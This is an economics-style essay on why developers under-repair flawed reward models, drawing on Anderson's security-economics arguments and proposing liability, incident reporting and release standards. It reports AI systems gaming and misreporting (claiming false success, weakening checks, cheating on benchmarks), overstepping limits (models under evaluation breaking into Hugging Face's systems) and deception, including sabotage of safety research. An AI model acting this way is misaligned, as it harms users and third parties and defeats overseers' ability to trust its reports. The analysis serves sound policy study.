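If a flaw does 100 units of harm and costs 5 to repair, an owner that bears the whole loss and is sure to notice it will repair the flaw. An owner that bears only 10% of the loss and has a 30% chance of noticing it has an expected cost of 100 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 3, so it leaves the flaw in place, even though a repair would leave everyone together 95 better off. This owner would make the repair only if the flaw did more than 5/0.03, or about 167, units of harm.

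The chance that the owner notices a loss belongs in the formula because an owner can't respond to a loss it hasn't connected with the evaluator. The loss is just as large when the owner overlooks it. Telling the owner about the connection is therefore sometimes enough to get the evaluator repaired, but not always.

| Owner's share of the loss | Chance of noticing | Expected cost | Worth a repair costing 5? |
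|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3 | No |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | Yes |
| 40% | 30% | 12 | Yes |
| 4% | 100% | 4 | No |

In the second row, telling the owner about the flaw is enough to get it fixed. In the last row, the owner knows about the flaw but still has no financial reason to fix it.

The rule leaves out anything the owner gains from the exploit. If an owner would bear 50 of the loss but the exploit also brings in 48 of revenue, for instance because users enjoy flattery, only the net loss of 2 should be compared with the cost of repair. The loss should also include only what the repair would prevent, which may be very little if the policy soon switches to another exploit, as in Lyu and colleagues' blocking experiments.

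Owners who bear a small share of the loss also tend to choose cheap repairs over thorough ones. In this example, the owner knows about a flaw that causes 100 units of harm.

| Repair | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit to an owner bearing all the harm | Net benefit to an owner bearing 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for one exploit | 2 | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Broad repair | 40 | 90 | 50 | −13 |

The first owner pays for the broad repair. The second patches one exploit and leaves 80 of the harm in place.

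### Banks that didn't pay for fraud

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, made a similar argument about computer systems in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He wrote that we should expect trouble whenever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

His main example is fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

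Four countries are a small sample, and their banks probably differed in other ways. But we can at least rule out the explanation that American banks simply bought more protection.

Anderson also reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computer from attack, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop someone using that computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the attacks come from. The operators could then press their customers to install protection, or supply it themselves.

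By Varian's reasoning, whoever is best placed to prevent the harm should bear the loss. For a reward model that is nearly always the developer, because nobody else can see the model's scores or retrain it. But the developer has no record of the harm a badly chosen reward has done, whereas the banks could see a stolen $200 in somebody's account.

### Where the costs have fallen

Developers bear some of the losses. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on describing its work to users. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that, according to the Wall Street Journal,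 the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a trade-off between the model's greater persistence and its unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI hasn't traced these faults to a particular reward signal, but they are the kind one would expect from graders that reward finished tasks and confident reports without checking how the model did the work. Whatever the cause, OpenAI had paid to train a model it couldn't sell as planned. The loss was limited, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

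When a model is released with bad habits, its users bear the consequences. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the research group Transluce's study of real coding sessions. AI agents often claimed more success than they had achieved, or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. At that rate, a programmer who runs 200 sessions would have about four with such a case and would have to work out which ones they were.

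The programmer can also do little to correct the habit. In a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, models cheated in 80% of attempts, and asking them not to cheat did not change that rate. When the prompt asked them to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, they cheated in 95% of attempts.

Exploiting an evaluator can harm people who have no dealings with the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to their test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected. OpenAI had to pay for an investigation, but the intrusion harmed Hugging Face.

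The same report says that OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through as models and training tasks become more complex. The repair rule predicts this. OpenAI has noticed these hacks and they spoil its own training, so a patch is usually worth the money. But the claim covers only the hacks that OpenAI observed. If a developer noticed 30% of its reward hacks and patched 95% of those, it would have patched 28.5% of the total, and training would go on reinforcing the rest.

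### Liability

The most direct way to raise an owner's share of the loss is to make the owner compensate the people it harms. In the example above, raising the owner's share from 10% to 40% increases its expected loss from 3 to 12, which is enough to justify the repair.

Anderson's account of the banks suggests that the burden of proof matters as much as the rule. British customers could win a dispute in principle, but hardly any had the evidence. Someone harmed by an AI model would have much the same problem, because the developer owns the records of how it rewarded the model. If victims can prove their case one time in ten, $100 of harm costs the developer only $10 on average. Small losses may never reach court. If a million people each lose $2 worth of time, they lose $2 million in total, but none of them has a reason to sue.

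Putting the burden of proof on the developer would help with the missing evidence. It might also discourage developers from looking for flaws, since a victim's lawyer could use the documents from an internal investigation. If that fear cut the chance of noticing from 30% to 5%, an owner with a 40% share would have an expected cost of 2, less than the 3 it had before it was liable. Lower damages for developers that find and report their own flaws might avoid this.

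### Customers who leave

Customers can punish a developer only for flaws that they can see. Anderson illustrates this problem using George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. The market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad cars worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average of $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

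Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers get nothing for improving it (quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007)). A developer considering a broad repair to a reward model faces a similar problem if customers can't tell the resulting model from one that was only patched.

Models can also cheat on the benchmarks that should help customers tell the difference. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark. The auditor, another AI model, judged that in 63% of the successful attempts Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. A customer who chose a model by its score would learn less than expected about how well it handles new problems.

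Customers who notice a flaw may still stay. If switching to a rival takes $50 worth of trouble, a customer will put up with a flaw that costs them $30. A rival may also gain little by pointing the flaw out, as with the hotel's hidden charges. Customers did get OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but few flaws are that obvious. And an outsider harmed by a model may not be a customer, and so can't switch to a rival.

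### Incident reporting

A duty to report incidents mainly makes it more likely that someone notices an exploit. It also gives victims evidence and customers a reason to leave, which can strengthen the other remedies. Reports help other developers, whose evaluators may have the same flaw. But the developer that reports gets bad publicity while its rivals benefit, which is a good reason to make reporting mandatory.

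*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident although it had no legal duty to do so. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the incident, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

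Most of the harm from exploited evaluators would fall far below these thresholds. If an agent's false reports of success cost each of a million users $100, the total is $100 million, a tenth of the financial threshold, and nobody would call any single loss an incident. A lower threshold would catch more of this harm but also produce more reports to read. For widespread minor harm, regular figures on how often a model misreports its work would probably be more useful than incident reports.

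### Release standards

Under a release standard, the developer bears the loss from a flawed model before users do. If a model fails the standard, the developer loses sales until it has a better one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This works even if no victim sues or notices the flaw.

OpenAI set that standard itself. Its broader safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is also voluntary, although Fortune (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act obliges leading AI developers to adopt such a policy. A voluntary standard puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't have one. When OpenAI paused some of its work on models in August 2026, Anthropic had just said that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies might have different release schedules just as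 both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

A small example shows why this matters. Releasing a flawed model would cost its developer 10 in complaints and lost customers.

| | Cost of releasing | Cost of holding back | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals release their own models | 10 | 15 | Release |
| Rivals must meet the same standard | 10 | 4 | Hold back |

OpenAI has made this argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI said that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and that its own pause in training and evaluation had hurt it competitively. In a separate statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. The argument is sound even though OpenAI would benefit from rules that slowed its rivals while it was being careful.

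Somebody also has to test whether a model meets the standard. Anderson compares two schemes for evaluating secure computer systems. Under the Orange Book, the American government evaluated the systems and relied on the results. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller chose and paid the evaluator, and so had a reason to look for one that charged little and asked few questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed cases under the Common Criteria and found that it hadn't worked satisfactorily in any of them. OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. If developers choose and pay those auditors, the auditors will also have an incentive to be lenient.

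A release standard would not have prevented the intrusion on Hugging Face either, because the models were still under evaluation. Jain said that OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, but that its bar for release is extremely high. Booth reported in July that no laws governed the security of models that companies use internally. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. This requirement would put some of the burden on the developer while the policy is learning its exploits.

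### Whether developers pay in the end

One could object that none of this is necessary because the developer always bears the loss in the end. An exploited evaluator produces a worse model, and the developer has to sell that model.

This is right for some flaws. A policy that answers every mathematics problem with a promise to solve it is worthless, so the developer bears the whole loss and can hardly miss it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for customers to complain. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring OpenAI's models takes about a fifth of the computing power used in development, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers.

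But the objection assumes that the flaw makes the product worse for the person who buys it. Flattery can make a product more attractive, and a model's intrusion on another company during a test doesn't make a customer's answers worse. The objection also assumes that the product is worse than the alternatives. Rogero reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Qwen cheated on tests. If every coding agent exaggerates its success about equally, a customer gains nothing by switching, and no developer loses sales to the others.

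Developers may also repair a flaw only where people are likely to see it. Rogero describes Anthropic research in which a model that had learned to reward hack also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Delaying fixes can also be a sensible business decision. Anderson argues that a philosophy often associated with Microsoft, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", is perfectly rational in markets where an early lead is valuable. Customers then have to deal with the flaws in the first two versions.

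The careless banks did eventually pay, once fraud had become an epidemic. The repair rule shows how much such a delay can harm everyone else. Suppose a flaw does 20 units of harm in its first year, and the harm doubles each year because more people use the model. The owner bears 10% of the harm, has a 30% chance of noticing, and looks one year ahead when it decides whether to spend 5 units on a repair. It won't act until a year's harm exceeds 167 units, which happens in the fifth year. By the start of that year, the flaw has done 300 units of harm, 270 of them to other people.
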